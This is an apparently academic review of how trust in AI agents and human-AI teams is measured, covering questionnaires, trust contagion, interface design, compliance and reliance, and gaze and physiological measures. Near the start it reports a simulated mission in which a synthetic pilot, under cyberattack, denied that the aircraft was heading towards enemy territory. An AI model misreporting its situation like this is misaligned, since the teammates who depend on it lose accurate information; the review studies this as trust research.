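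The matched questions give better evidence that people judged the agent and their human teammate separately. People were more comfortable giving the human than the agent a critical task they couldn't monitor (3.63 versus 2.67), and more willing to give the human the benefit of the doubt (3.76 versus 3.21).

Trust in the agent fell from 4.09 to 3.54 between the sessions. The researchers suggest that a bad opinion formed in the first session carried over into the second. The timing of the second questionnaire may also have mattered, because it came after the tenth mission, in which a simulated cyberattack sent the aircraft towards enemy territory while the synthetic pilot denied it. Only 41% of the teams dealt with the attack successfully. Some of the earlier faults were in an information display that the pilot and photographer shared. A lower rating of "the synthetic pilot" could therefore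 reflect the pilot's behaviour, the system's poor security or a faulty display.

### When the person makes the mistake

In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Draper and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual arrangement by making the human the unreliable member. Seventy-seven people played students getting help with a course schedule from an adviser. In four of the five versions, an AI checked the adviser's work, either automatically or when the adviser asked it to. The participants then rated three statements about the adviser, such as "The advisor is trustworthy". Those who had seen the AI also rated the same statements about "the AI assistant" and "the advisor-AI team".

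Trust in the adviser differed significantly between versions, but trust in the AI and in the team did not. Trust in the adviser averaged between 6.00 and 6.18 out of 7 in the three versions without a mistake, 5.56 when the AI automatically caught a mistake, and 4.90 when the adviser asked the AI to check and it found one. These results suggest that participants blamed the team member who had made the mistake.

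This is not strong evidence that trust in the team was unaffected. Each version had only 11 to 18 participants, and the difference in a separate 1-to-100 rating of the whole advising system narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The AI also never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether a faulty AI would lower trust in the adviser who uses it.

Every participant also ended up with a correct schedule, and in phase 3 of the Minecraft missions the working vehicle went to help the broken one. People may keep trusting a team because it recovers from a member's failure, but neither experiment compared teams that recovered with teams that didn't.

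### From trust in members to trust in the team

In the Minecraft data, the Blue 1 operators' average rating of their vehicle, the other operator and the coordinator fell from 6.41 to 5.94 in phase 3, while their rating of the team stayed at about 6.5. This doesn't fit the simple theory that trust in a team is the average of trust in its members.

Another theory is that people trust a team only as much as its least trusted member. *Team Negotiation and Perceptions of Trustworthiness* (Naquin and Kurtzberg, 2009) reports two studies of human negotiating teams in which trust in the team was lower than average trust in its members and statistically equivalent to trust in the least trusted one. For the Blue 1 operators, this theory predicts a team rating of 4.95 or lower in phase 3, even further from the actual figure. The kind of team may explain the difference, because one dishonest negotiator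 can spoil an agreement however honest the others are, whereas a working vehicle can rescue a broken one.

Huang and colleagues (2020) argue that team trust is distributed among the people involved and changes as they interact, so it is not a sum of individual trusts. Their argument builds on interactive team cognition, a theory in which a team's thinking takes place in the interactions between its members and is more than the sum of what each member knows. They therefore doubt that surveys and behavioural markers are as useful for team trust as for trust in individual teammates. They propose studying networks of interactions instead, and acknowledge that this approach still needs experimental data.

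Suppose two operators each rate their trust in "my team" at 6 out of 7, but double-check every position the other reports. Their ratings would indicate high trust, while their messages might suggest low trust. But the messages are ambiguous too, because careful teams also double-check positions when their members trust each other.

The Minecraft researchers knew of these doubts and used a survey to see whether it could still reveal differences between individual and team trust. It did, but the differences may not be in what Huang and colleagues call team trust. The statement "I can rely on my team" measures one person's attitude towards a team, and two operators could both agree with it while the team as a whole worked in a distrustful way.

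### Pairs and larger teams

Whether a question about the team adds anything may depend on team size. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, had teams plan a fitness app by text chat. In some teams, one member was presented as an AI but was actually another participant who had practised writing like one. The researchers used separate questionnaires for trust in a teammate and trust in the team.

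In 247 two-member teams, trust in the teammate and trust in the team correlated at 0.82, so the two scores shared about 67% of their variance. In 106 three-member teams, the correlation was 0.42, or about 18% of the variance. One would expect this difference if "my team" and "my team member" mean nearly the same thing to someone with only one teammate. However, the researchers took both measurements at the same time in the pairs, while in the larger teams they measured trust in the teammate earlier than trust in the team and averaged the answers of two people. Either difference in method could have changed the correlation.

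Most of the papers that Hughes and Habli classified paired one person with one AI. If such pairs blur the distinction between trust in the AI and trust in the team, much of the existing research cannot separate the two.

When a team includes several people, researchers have to decide how to combine their ratings. Chung and colleagues had 30 teams, each with two people and two agents, move coloured blocks to a drop zone. The people found the blocks and gave the agents commands. Both agents were perfectly reliable, both were 50% reliable, or there was one of each. After each of ten trials, both people rated every teammate and the team. The researchers used these ratings to calculate team-level trust in each teammate and in the team, and how far the two people disagreed about each.

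Members of teams that finished faster trusted their team more and agreed more in their ratings. This is an association, and finishing quickly could itself raise trust. But it suggests that disagreement is worth recording, as Nols, Ulfert-Blank and Parush also argue in *Trust Dispersion and Effective Human-AI Collaboration*.

Disagreement may also mean that people are rating different objects. If one operator gives "the vehicle" 9 out of 10 and another gives it 3, the first may have been rating the planner and the second the radio.

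### Trust passed from one person to another

People in a team also hear what their teammates think of an agent. Guo, Yang and Shi (2023), in *TIP*, built a mathematical model of how this affects trust. In the model, each person has a store of good experience with a robot, *a*, and a store of bad experience, *b*. Their expected trust in it is:

trust = a / (a + b)

Working with the robot adds to *a* when it succeeds and to *b* when it fails. A teammate's opinion can also add to either store. If the teammate trusts the robot less than the person does, the store of bad experience grows by:

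increase in b = w × (trust in the teammate) × (own trust in the robot − teammate's trust in the robot)

Here w is how strongly the person responds to bad reports. If the teammate trusts the robot more, a matching formula adds to *a* instead.

Suppose an operator has had 8 units of good experience with a drone and 2 of bad, which puts their trust in it at 0.80. A teammate then reports a trust of 0.40. If w is 5 and the operator trusts the teammate at 0.9, *b* grows by 5 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 1.8, and the operator's trust in the drone falls to 8 / 11.8, or 0.68. If the operator trusts the teammate at only 0.3, trust in the drone falls to 0.75. The drone has done nothing in the meantime, so the difference between 0.68 and 0.75 comes entirely from the operator's trust in the teammate.

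Guo and colleagues tested the model on 15 pairs of people who searched for threats with two drones, one 90% accurate and the other 60% accurate. In each of 15 sessions, each person worked with one drone, rated their trust in it and sent the rating to their teammate. Each then rated the drone their teammate had used. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's typical error was 0.057 for the better drone and 0.082 for the worse one. The model fitted the ratings significantly better than a version that used only direct experience.

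Some of this advantage was to be expected, because the full model had extra parameters for teammates' reports, and the researchers fitted it separately to each person's ratings of each drone. The procedure also made those reports unusually influential, because participants saw their teammate's score just before rating a drone they had not used in that session. In a real team, people might hear such opinions late, in passing or not at all.

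For *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025) interviewed 36 people who had worked in three-member teams with an AI. In a laboratory experiment with 40 participants, Duan and colleagues linked pairs of teams, each with two people and an AI, in a simulated reconnaissance task with remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. People formed their opinion of the AI within a team by working with it, but between teams they were more easily swayed by distrust they heard from others.

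A low rating based on a colleague's complaint can still be a rating of the AI, but it is poor evidence of how the AI behaved toward the rater. A researcher who fixed the AI might see no improvement in the rating until the colleague changed their mind.

Participants in this experiment also favoured their own group, both in how much they trusted the person spreading an opinion and in their trust at the team level. Similar loyalty might help explain why the Minecraft operators' trust in "my team" stayed so high. They had met only that day, but the word "my" may have been enough to make them reluctant to rate the team lower.

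## Experiments that change the interface

Suppose a researcher records one drive of the ground vehicle and replays it to two groups of operators, so the planner makes the same turns for both. One group follows the drive on the old map, which shows only a marker, and the other on a new map that also shows how soft the ground is. If the second group gives "the vehicle" a higher trust rating, the map caused the difference, since nothing else changed.

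The map can affect the rating without being what the operators trust. It could have raised the rating in at least three ways:

- *Better evidence*: the map shows that the planner avoided soft ground, so operators learn something true about the planner and trust it more.
- *General lift*: the map is pleasant and easy to read, and this good impression raises whatever operators rate next.
- *Rating the display*: operators take "the vehicle" to include the map, and they prefer the new one.

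If the planner is good, all three predict higher trust. To tell them apart, the researcher also needs a poor planner and a rating of something the map doesn't show, such as the brakes. The table gives invented averages on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Map, and why trust changed | Vehicle with good planner | Vehicle with poor planner | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old map | 5.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| New map, better evidence | 5.8 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
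| New map, general lift | 5.6 | 4.6 | 5.1 |
| New map, rating the display | 5.6 | 4.6 | 4.5 |

If the new map gives operators better evidence, it lowers their trust in the poor planner by exposing its mistakes. If it raises trust in general, their rating of the brakes also rises. To check whether operators were rating the display, the researcher could tell them that the same planner will be shown on the old map again tomorrow, then ask for a new rating. Operators who had counted the map as part of the vehicle should lower their rating. Real results would be harder to interpret, because operators' opinion of the planner can affect their rating of the brakes, and a map that showed only favorable information would raise trust in both planners.

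### Telling people more about the machine

The transparency experiment that Wright and colleagues reanalysed varied what an agent showed about its reasoning. In *The impact of cognitive feedback on judgment performance and trust* (2008), Seong and Bisantz also varied the quality of the machine. Participants identified aircraft using a computerised aid, and some had a better aid than others. Some participants also received "meta-information", or information about the aid itself, such as how it reaches its judgments and how well it performs.

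With this information, participants' trust matched the aid's quality more closely. They also made better judgments and could compensate for a poor aid. We would expect these results if the information gave participants better evidence about the aid. If they had merely liked having more on the screen, their trust in good and bad aids should have differed less. Some participants may still have been rating the information along with the aid, but that can't easily explain why their trust followed the aid's quality.

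Two driving-simulator experiments changed what people knew about an automated car without changing its screen. In the first, 31 people rode in a car that overtook other traffic on a motorway by itself. For about half of them, the automation failed midway and the car stopped at the roadside. This group's trust, measured on a shortened Jian scale, fell from 5.69 to 5.06 out of 7, then recovered to 5.74 as the drive went on.

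The second experiment had 47 participants. Before the drive, some learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, can confuse the sensors, and that the car then stops safely. They also went through such a failure in practice. When the automation later failed, trust dropped from 5.60 to 5.13 among people without this preparation, but only from 5.75 to 5.67 among those with it.

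A general increase in trust is unlikely to explain the result, because before the drive began, trust averaged 5.19 among prepared participants and 5.33 among the others, which is not a significant difference. The information seems to have mattered only once something went wrong. Practice alone probably does not explain the result either. Everyone in the first experiment had also experienced a failure in practice, without being told the reason, and trust still fell when the car failed again.

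The evidence is limited, though. The two groups that experienced the failure in the second experiment had 11 and 12 people, and the researchers tested each group's dip separately but not whether the dips differed. They also used seven items right after the failure but five just before it and at the next measurement, so the change of items may explain part of a dip. Two of the three groups whose cars never failed also dipped by about 0.1 at the same point.

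The scores also don't show what the prepared participants were trusting. Someone who knew that glare had confused the sensors might have kept trusting the steering software and answered questions about "the system" with that software in mind. Someone else might have been rating the whole car and not been surprised by the sensor problem.

### Making a chatbot more humanlike

The smart-home experiment with one voice or four changed how humanlike the automation seemed only through its names and voices. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) changed more than names and voices. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, to chat with a chatbot about everyday topics such as food. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI, and GPT-4o wrote all the replies.

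The researchers made four versions of the chatbot by varying its design and its social behaviour. The humanlike design had a human emoji, a first name such as Alex, an informal tone and replies that varied in speed and length. The machinelike design had a robot emoji and a steady, neutral delivery. The sociable versions were warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the others kept to the facts.

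Afterwards, participants answered three questions about trust: how much they trusted "the AI system", whether they trusted its information to be correct, and whether they would trust it more than other humans. They also played one round of a trust game for money. Each participant had 100 points and could send any number of them to the AI, which received three times that number and decided how many to return. For example, a participant who sent 40 points would finish with 120 if the AI returned half of what it received and 60 if it returned nothing. The researchers used the number of points sent as the behavioural measure of trust.

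Participants did find the most humanlike version of the chatbot more humanlike than the least, by 0.39 points on a five-point scale. But across the whole sample, neither the trust questions nor the game showed a significant increase in trust. In the game, the two versions differed by 0.002 standard deviations, and further tests ruled out even a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Participants sent the humanlike version more messages, so they did respond to the difference.

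A general lift should have raised ratings of most good qualities. Ratings rose on seven of ten attributes, but not on competence or intelligence. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust did not rise because people had no new reason to think the AI was capable or shared their goals. This would fit the better-evidence explanation, since an emoji and a friendly tone give little evidence of whether a chatbot is right.

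The results differed between countries. In Brazil, humanlike design raised self-reported trust, people's wish to use the AI again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, all three ratings fell when the chatbot had the humanlike design without the sociable behaviour. One would expect the ratings to move together like this if the design raised or lowered ratings in general. However, the researchers call these analyses exploratory. Six outcomes, three humanlike versions and six countries make 108 comparisons, of which about five would be significant by chance. With 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only fairly large effects.

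The game and the questions may also have measured trust in different qualities, since a person could trust the chatbot's recipes completely and still send it nothing. The researchers told participants that the AI's goal was to maximise its own points, so the game tested whether people expected a self-interested player to share.

This method is also difficult to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's words are both its output and its display. The emoji and the delays belong to the interface, but the follow-up questions are part of the agent's behaviour. The sociable version changed both, so if trust had risen, the researchers couldn't have attributed the rise to the interface alone.

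In an earlier study by the same researchers, with 1,100 people in ten countries, 75% of participants rated the chatbot as conscious to some degree when the questionnaire offered the word "conscious". When they explained in their own words what made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, while 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed and 23% how fast it replied. People will apparently rate a quality they had not been thinking about, and they may do the same when asked about their trust in the agent, the system or the interface.

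### Trust in "this explanation"

Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, asked participants about the display itself. The 196 participants imagined running a company and choosing between machine-learning models that recognise handwritten digits. One group of 96 saw only each model's accuracy as a percentage. The other 100 also saw pictures made by Unsupervised DeepView, a method that plots every image in a dataset as a point and marks those on which the model is uncertain or easy to fool. Example images, labelled "certain" or "uncertain", appeared beside the plot.

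Participants then completed ten items from a German version of the Jian scale, with "the explanation" in place of "the system". They rated statements such as "This explanation is reliable" and "This explanation is misleading". The group with pictures was asked to think only of the pictures, and the other group only of the percentages.

The groups did not differ significantly on the trust items (p = 0.933). The group with pictures was slightly more distrustful. Newen and colleagues call this difference significant, but its p-value of 0.070 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. They suspect that people rated the pictures worse because they found them hard to understand, since one distrust item is about whether the explanation "acts obscurely".

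These scores are very weak evidence about trust in the models. A good explanation of a bad model deserves a high rating, just as a map deserves trust if it promptly shows the vehicle driving into a swamp. In the same study, the group with pictures compared two equally accurate models and rated the one with far fewer uncertain points better on five qualities, including trustworthiness (averages of 2.91 and 3.51 on a six-point scale, where lower is better). These participants rated the two models differently but gave the explanation only one set of ratings, so those ratings can't measure trust in either model.

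The ratings of the two models also show how a display can change trust in the model behind it. Since the stated accuracies were equal, participants must have relied on the pictures to tell the models apart. Of the 85 who gave reasons, 36 accepted the display's labels and cited the number of certain or uncertain points. Another 29 partly checked the labels by considering whether they made sense for individual images, for example whether the digits marked "uncertain" were badly written.

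Changing the noun left some items unclear. "I mistrust the decisions of the explanation" is odd because a picture makes no decisions. Some people may have rated the model instead, or the DeepView software that drew the picture.

Researchers could ask the same questions about the display and the machine, but the answers might not be independent. In one simulated process plant, distrust in one function of an automatic component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component. If operators regard planning and mapping as two functions of one vehicle, a late map could lower their ratings of the planner even when they answer sincerely.

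### Controls that draw attention to errors

An interface also includes controls, which can affect what people notice. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review 90 images from what they believed was an AI that finds faces. The researchers had prepared the results by hand, and 80% were correct in each of three rounds. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong. The others also corrected the mistakes by deleting boxes or drawing new ones around faces.

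The difference in trust was not significant in this experiment, although, according to the paper's abstract, giving feedback of this kind lowered trust. That finding comes from an earlier study by the same researchers. Two of the four groups in the new analysis reuse data from that study, so the new analysis isn't an independent replication. The difference in estimated accuracy narrowly missed significance. The clearest result was that people who corrected the boxes thought the AI had worsened more over the three rounds, although it had not changed.

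In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a program sorted passages from textbooks into history and computer science. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the program's answers, and some both corrected its answers and changed its list of the most relevant words. The type of feedback did not significantly affect trust in either experiment. This time, participants in all groups thought the program was becoming more accurate, although its accuracy also stayed at 80%.

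Honeycutt and colleagues think that people remember errors better after spending time correcting them. The three explanations don't quite cover this case. Everyone had the same evidence about the AI, but the controls may have changed how much weight people gave to each part of it. An operator who has to redraw the route by hand after each wrong turn may likewise remember the planner as worse than an operator who only presses "reject" does. If so, both would be rating the planner, but the controls would have lowered the first operator's rating.

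### Where trust and usability overlap

A display can also raise a trust score because the questionnaire asks about usability. Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust with three statements adapted from Madsen and Gregor's questionnaire. One concerned reliability, another compared the output with a competent person's, and the third was "It is easy to follow what the system does". Suppose a clearer screen raises the answer to the third statement from 3 to 6, while the other two stay at 4. The trust score rises from 3.67 to 4.67, although the operator's opinion of the machine's work has not changed.

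Removing such items would not remove the overlap. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes evidence that people take an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging its content, so its mere presence can increase their trust. Research on partly automated cars also found that the usability and looks of a built-in screen wrongly affected drivers' experience of the vehicle. These findings resemble a general lift in ratings, which can affect answers even to questions that aren't about screens.

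Trust in the agent may also affect how operators rate the interface. An operator annoyed by the planner's detours might call the map confusing. A high correlation between usability and trust therefore does not show which affected the other, and an experiment that changes the screen can test only whether the screen affects trust.

It can be reasonable for usability to affect trust, because a usable screen can improve results. For example, an operator who sees a warning about soft ground in time can approve a detour, and the supplies arrive. That operator has good reason to trust the planner and screen together more, even though the same planner would have failed with a worse screen.

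### The agent behind the screen

One could object that these distinctions make no difference, because users only encounter the agent through an interface. The operator sees the planner only through the map, so perhaps "trust in the planner" can only mean trust in the planner as the map shows it.

The reply confuses the evidence for trust with its object. Someone who reads a thermometer at the window forms a belief about the weather, not about the thermometer. Psychologists describe this kind of inference with the lens model, in which people use visible cues of varying reliability to judge something they can't observe. *Trust, Automation, and Feedback* (2012) applies the model to trust in decision aids and draws lessons for display design. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) also builds on the model and treats a system's actual trustworthiness as something people have to infer.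 Two people can therefore reach different opinions of the same system.

Researchers can also measure the agent's performance outside the interface, by recording whether the supplies reached the depot, and show every operator the same delivery record. If the new map raised trust by giving operators better evidence about the planner, much of its advantage should disappear once they all know how the planner performed. The record should reduce that advantage less if operators were rating the map itself.

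The reply is stronger when people can't check the results. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice and never learns whether it was good can judge the chatbot by little besides the conversation. If an operator will only ever use one screen, their trust in the planner and map together may also best predict whether they will send the vehicle out. But an engineer who wants to raise that trust still needs to know whether to work on the map or the planner.

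## Behavioural and physiological measures

An engineer could also study what operators do with the ground vehicle instead of asking them about it. A log records that an operator took over the steering, regardless of how the operator would have interpreted the word "vehicle" on a questionnaire. Working out why the operator took over is difficult. Kohn and colleagues describe this as an example of the inverse problem, in which researchers see only a behaviour and have to infer its causes. Distrust is one possible cause of a takeover, and the operator may distrust the planner, the radio or the map.

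### What each behaviour responds to

The table lists seven behaviours that researchers use as signs of trust or distrust.

| Behaviour | What the person responds to | What else affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Following advice | One alert or recommendation | Workload; whether the person had already reached the same conclusion |
| Leaving an alarm system unwatched | The absence of an alert | Workload; other tasks that need attention |
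| Delegating a task | The automation for that task | How demanding the task is; how awkward the switch is |
| Taking over | The machine's current action, as the screen shows it | Self-confidence; risk; spare time |
| Checking | One action or recommendation | The time and effort a check costs; boredom |
| Looking away | The part of the screen that shows the automation | Where the person's other tasks appear |
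| Sending money in a trust game | The partner's expected generosity | Willingness to gamble |

Lee and Moray proposed in 1994 that operators use automation when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in doing the task by hand. Suppose two operators both rate their trust in the planner at 6 out of 10, but one rates their confidence in their own steering at 8 and the other at 4. Only the first has a reason to take over, so their logged behaviour would differ even though they trust the planner equally. Lee and Moray also thought that operators dislike switching between manual and automatic control. A takeover is therefore better evidence of distrust than leaving the machine alone is of trust, especially if taking over means going through three menus.

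How often people check depends on how long each check takes. Some experimenters make participants wait 30 seconds for each check, to imitate the time it would take in real work. An operator who can check a route at a glance may do so even if they trust the planner, while one who has to wait may accept a route they doubt. Kohn and colleagues also cite evidence that people check more when they have too little to do.

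A quick response can be a sign of trust or distrust, depending on what the person is responding to. When someone accepts advice quickly, researchers interpret this as trust, since the person did not stop to evaluate the advice. They also interpret a slow response as trust when the automation should have handled the event, since the person was not expecting to step in. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence for this second interpretation as mixed.

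The trust game, which Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used with their chatbot, is less closely related to the machine's work because it tests whether people expect generosity rather than skill.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguished compliance with a system's warnings from reliance on the absence of warnings. The two should depend on different kinds of error.

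Suppose the ground vehicle crosses 100 stretches of ground, 20 of which are too soft, and an alarm warns the operator about soft ground. One alarm sounds for all 20 soft stretches and also for 20 firm ones, so only half of its warnings are correct, but the ground is firm all 60 times it stays silent. A second alarm sounds for only 10 of the soft stretches and never for a firm one, so all of its warnings are correct, but the ground is soft on 10 of the 90 occasions when it stays silent. A sensible operator would comply less with the first alarm's warnings but could safely rely on its silence. With the second alarm, the operator would comply with every warning but keep watching the ground between warnings. False alarms would therefore lower compliance, and misses would lower reliance.

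Experiments support only part of this prediction. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was hard to read. Some had no aid, and the rest had one meant to speak when the gauge left its safe range. The aid was always right for one group. For the other two it was wrong on 32 of 80 trials, and its errors were all false alarms for one group and all misses for the other. The researchers measured joystick errors early in each trial, before any fault or alarm. Students who relied on the aid's silence could concentrate on the joystick then, so more errors suggested less reliance.

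The average error was 243 with the aid that gave false alarms and 182 with the one that missed faults. In the other two groups it was between 98 and 131. The difference between the two faulty aids was not significant. Students with the false-alarm aid steered significantly worse than those with the perfect aid, even on trials when the aid correctly gave no alarm. They had no reason to doubt the aid on those trials, because it never missed a fault and the researchers had told them which kind of error to expect.

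The same experiment shows why agreement with a machine is weak evidence of compliance. Students with the false-alarm aid agreed with 93% of its correct alarms but only 35% of its false ones. If they had all obeyed the aid without looking at the gauge, they would have agreed with both equally often, so many must have read the gauge and reached their own conclusion. Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers avoid this problem by asking for the person's own judgement first and counting only the cases where it differs from the machine's.

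Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, measured how 60 students made decisions without an aid and counted only the change when they had one. The students looked for the digit 3 in blurred grids of nine digits. In the aided trials, a red cue before the image indicated that the grid contained a 3, and a green cue that it did not. In two groups, the green cue was correct 90% of the time. Students relied on it when the red cue was correct 95% of the time, but not when the red cue was correct only 75% of the time. In the other two groups, changing the green cue's accuracy had no significant effect on compliance with the red cue, though with about 15 students per group the experiment could have missed a small effect.

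As with the eight gauges, people may have noticed false alarms more than misses. That explanation fits Dixon and colleagues' aid, which spoke only when it detected a fault, better than it fits Wiczorek and colleagues' experiment, where both kinds of cue were visible and students learned after every trial whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may instead be more afraid of missing a threat, so any doubt about the aid makes them more cautious.

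The results also suggest that compliance and reliance reflect trust in different things. Compliance with the red cue depended on that cue's own record, as if students were judging one kind of message. Reliance on the green cue also depended on the red cue's record, as if they were judging the whole device. An operator of the ground vehicle would have a further reason to treat silence this way, because it could mean firm ground, a broken sensor or a lost connection, whereas a warning that reaches the screen at least shows that the radio works. Reliance may therefore reflect trust in the wider system more than compliance does.

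### Army aviators and four kinds of automation

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), of the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, compared stated trust with use of automation more directly in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*. They tested 17 active-duty aviators (16 men) with an average of 2,188 flight hours. In each of four trials of about five minutes, the aviators used a joystick and a mouse to do four computer tasks at once: tracking a target, managing resources, monitoring a system and handling communications.

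A panel on the screen let participants automate any of the tasks. They could switch automation on unprompted, which the researchers call delegation, or after a prompt that appeared when their performance fell too low, which the researchers call compliance. Reliance here means how long the automation stayed on. Compliance and reliance therefore have different meanings from Meyer's. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

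Before the trials, the aviators completed a six-item questionnaire about their general tendency to trust automation. They rated their workload during the trials and completed the Jian trust scale after each one. Those with a greater tendency to trust automation gave higher ratings on the Jian scale (p = 0.047). But neither questionnaire predicted whether they delegated a task, whether they accepted a prompt or how long they left the automation on.

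Delegation depended on the task. Each of the 17 aviators completed four trials, so each task came up 68 times. They delegated resource management 59 times and tracking 51 times, but communications only 25 times and system monitoring 24 times. Acceptance of prompts depended on workload instead. The average workload rating was 20.8 when aviators accepted a prompt and 15.9 when they did not. Use did not differ significantly between 70% and 90% reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough.

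Delegation had an effect of 0.309 on how long the automation stayed on, and accepting a prompt had an effect of 0.193. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, these are about 31 and 19 percentage points of the task time. The researchers conclude that people use automation for longer when they choose it themselves. Timing could also explain the difference, because a prompt appeared only after performance had dropped, when less of the trial may have remained. If the two estimates are independent, the difference between them is about 1.75 times its standard error, just short of the usual threshold for significance.

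Task scores rose by about one point for every 10% increase in automation use, but the aviators' workload ratings did not fall. The researchers suggest that aviators kept monitoring the automation while it worked. A log of automation running for most of a trial is therefore not evidence that the aviator had stopped watching it.

The researchers describe their main result as a gap between belief and behaviour, and recommend measures that capture behaviour rather than belief. But the aviators rated "the system" once per trial, while the log recorded separate decisions about four kinds of automation. Suppose one aviator's trust in the four is 7, 6, 2 and 2 out of 7, and another's is 4.25 in each. Both might rate the system at 4.25, but the first has good reason to automate only two of the tasks. A single rating cannot explain why an aviator delegated one task and not another in the same trial.

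The effect of task type does not rule out trust as the cause, because the study did not ask about trust in the automation for each task. Aviators may have delegated resource management because it needed constant attention, as the researchers suggest, or because they trusted its automation more than the automation for communications. With only 17 people, the study could also have missed a moderate link between general trust and use. It is good evidence that an overall trust rating can be a poor guide to specific decisions, but weaker evidence that trust had no effect on them.

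Lee and See's theory also allows for a gap between trust and use, and Walker and colleagues say that workload and time limits can keep trust from leading to use. The smart-home experiment hinted at a similar gap, since the number of voices had a clear effect only on the ratings.

### Mistakes by the user

Some researchers want machines to estimate trust continuously and respond when it is too high or too low. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) tested a chatbot that does this. Fifteen people used it for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 logged steps. The software calculated one score for the person's trust and another for the chatbot's trustworthiness, both from 0 to 1. It classed the person as trusting too much if the trust score was above the trustworthiness score by more than a set threshold, and as trusting too little if it was below by more than that threshold.

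At each step, the trust score gave a weight of about 85% to the person's behaviour, meaning whether they accepted or rejected the answer, and the rest to their ratings. The trustworthiness score started from the result of the chatbot's underlying model on a general knowledge test and changed when a hidden observer recorded evidence for or against the chatbot.

Participants sometimes wrote malformed prompts, and the software did not flag them. The resulting drop in quality lowered the trustworthiness score as if the chatbot had caused it. Suppose a participant's trust score is 0.70 and the chatbot's trustworthiness score is 0.73, a good match. The participant then leaves a key fact out of a prompt, and the poor result lowers the trustworthiness score to 0.49. The trust score is now 0.21 too high, well above the study's thresholds of 0.06 to 0.08. The software would warn the participant that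 the system can make mistakes, even though the participant caused the error. Ding and colleagues had planned for ambiguous evidence of this kind, but in practice the software could not distinguish problems that started with the user from those that started with the chatbot.

The starting values caused a similar error. The chatbot always began with a trustworthiness score of 0.925, while the participants' trust scores began at an average of 0.658. All 15 participants therefore appeared to trust the chatbot too little before they had used it, although they rated their intention to trust it at an average of 5.0 out of 7.

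The behavioural part of the trust score counted accepting an answer as trust, whatever the participant's reason for accepting it. The researchers recorded 25 events that lowered the chatbot's trustworthiness score, and in 16 of these the participant's trust score did not change. Participants may have missed the faults, thought them unimportant or accepted the answers to save effort. One participant wanted a complete risk analysis but admitted, "I do not have the energy to read everything."

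Another participant lost trust because the chatbot misused legal terms, but acknowledged that translation might be to blame. A log would record only that the participant rejected the answer, not that they had considered two possible causes. Ding and colleagues conclude that future versions should record the evidence behind each score, since researchers cannot tell from the difference between two scores which side needs correcting.

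### Gaze

Eye tracking records where people look and for how long. Researchers usually interpret frequent or long looks at the automation as a sign of low trust, because people watch a machine more closely when they expect it to fail. Walker and colleagues describe a study of automated driving in which Hergeth and colleagues found a strong relationship between drivers' stated trust and how often they monitored the automation. The relationship was much stronger than among the Army aviators, possibly because the drivers' ratings and glances concerned the same automation, whereas the aviators gave one rating for four kinds.

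Kohn and colleagues consider eye tracking best suited to tasks where the automation, or the work it does, has a distinct area of the display. Dixon and colleagues' experiment had such a layout, with the gauge and the joystick task in separate parts of the screen, but it did not track eye movements. They describe an earlier experiment with simulated uncrewed aircraft that did. In that experiment, frequent false alarms made pilots look more at the gauges behind the alarms and less at their other tasks. The researchers could tell what the pilots were checking because the gauges had their own place on the screen.

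The ground vehicle's map is less suitable for measuring trust from glances because it shows the planner's route, the terrain and the vehicle's last reported position in one place. An operator who looks at the position marker may be checking the planner, the radio link or when the supplies will arrive. Kohn and colleagues caution that glances are relevant only when trust in the automation matters.

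Watching a display can also indicate trust in it. An operator who doubts the planner but trusts the map will look at the map often to catch mistakes. An operator who doubts the map has less reason to look at it and might call someone near the vehicle instead. If researchers treated every look at the map as distrust of the vehicle, the second operator would appear to trust the vehicle more than the first.

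### Skin, heart and brain

Skin conductance rises when people sweat, which can happen because of stress, excitement or a heavy workload. Heart rate also responds to stress and mental effort. Researchers use both on the theory that people are calmer when working with a machine they trust. But an operator might also be calm because the cargo is unimportant, or tense because they are hurrying to finish another task. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their analysis of trust because they considered them closer to measuring stress. Kohn and colleagues advise against using either as the main measure of trust until researchers have validated them further.

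Brain measures can distinguish some mental processes more directly. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp, and Kohn and colleagues report that it can indicate surprise in people watching imperfect automation. Functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks changes in blood oxygen, and researchers have used it to identify brain regions that become active when people see a machine make an error. Kohn and colleagues consider these methods promising but still largely exploratory.

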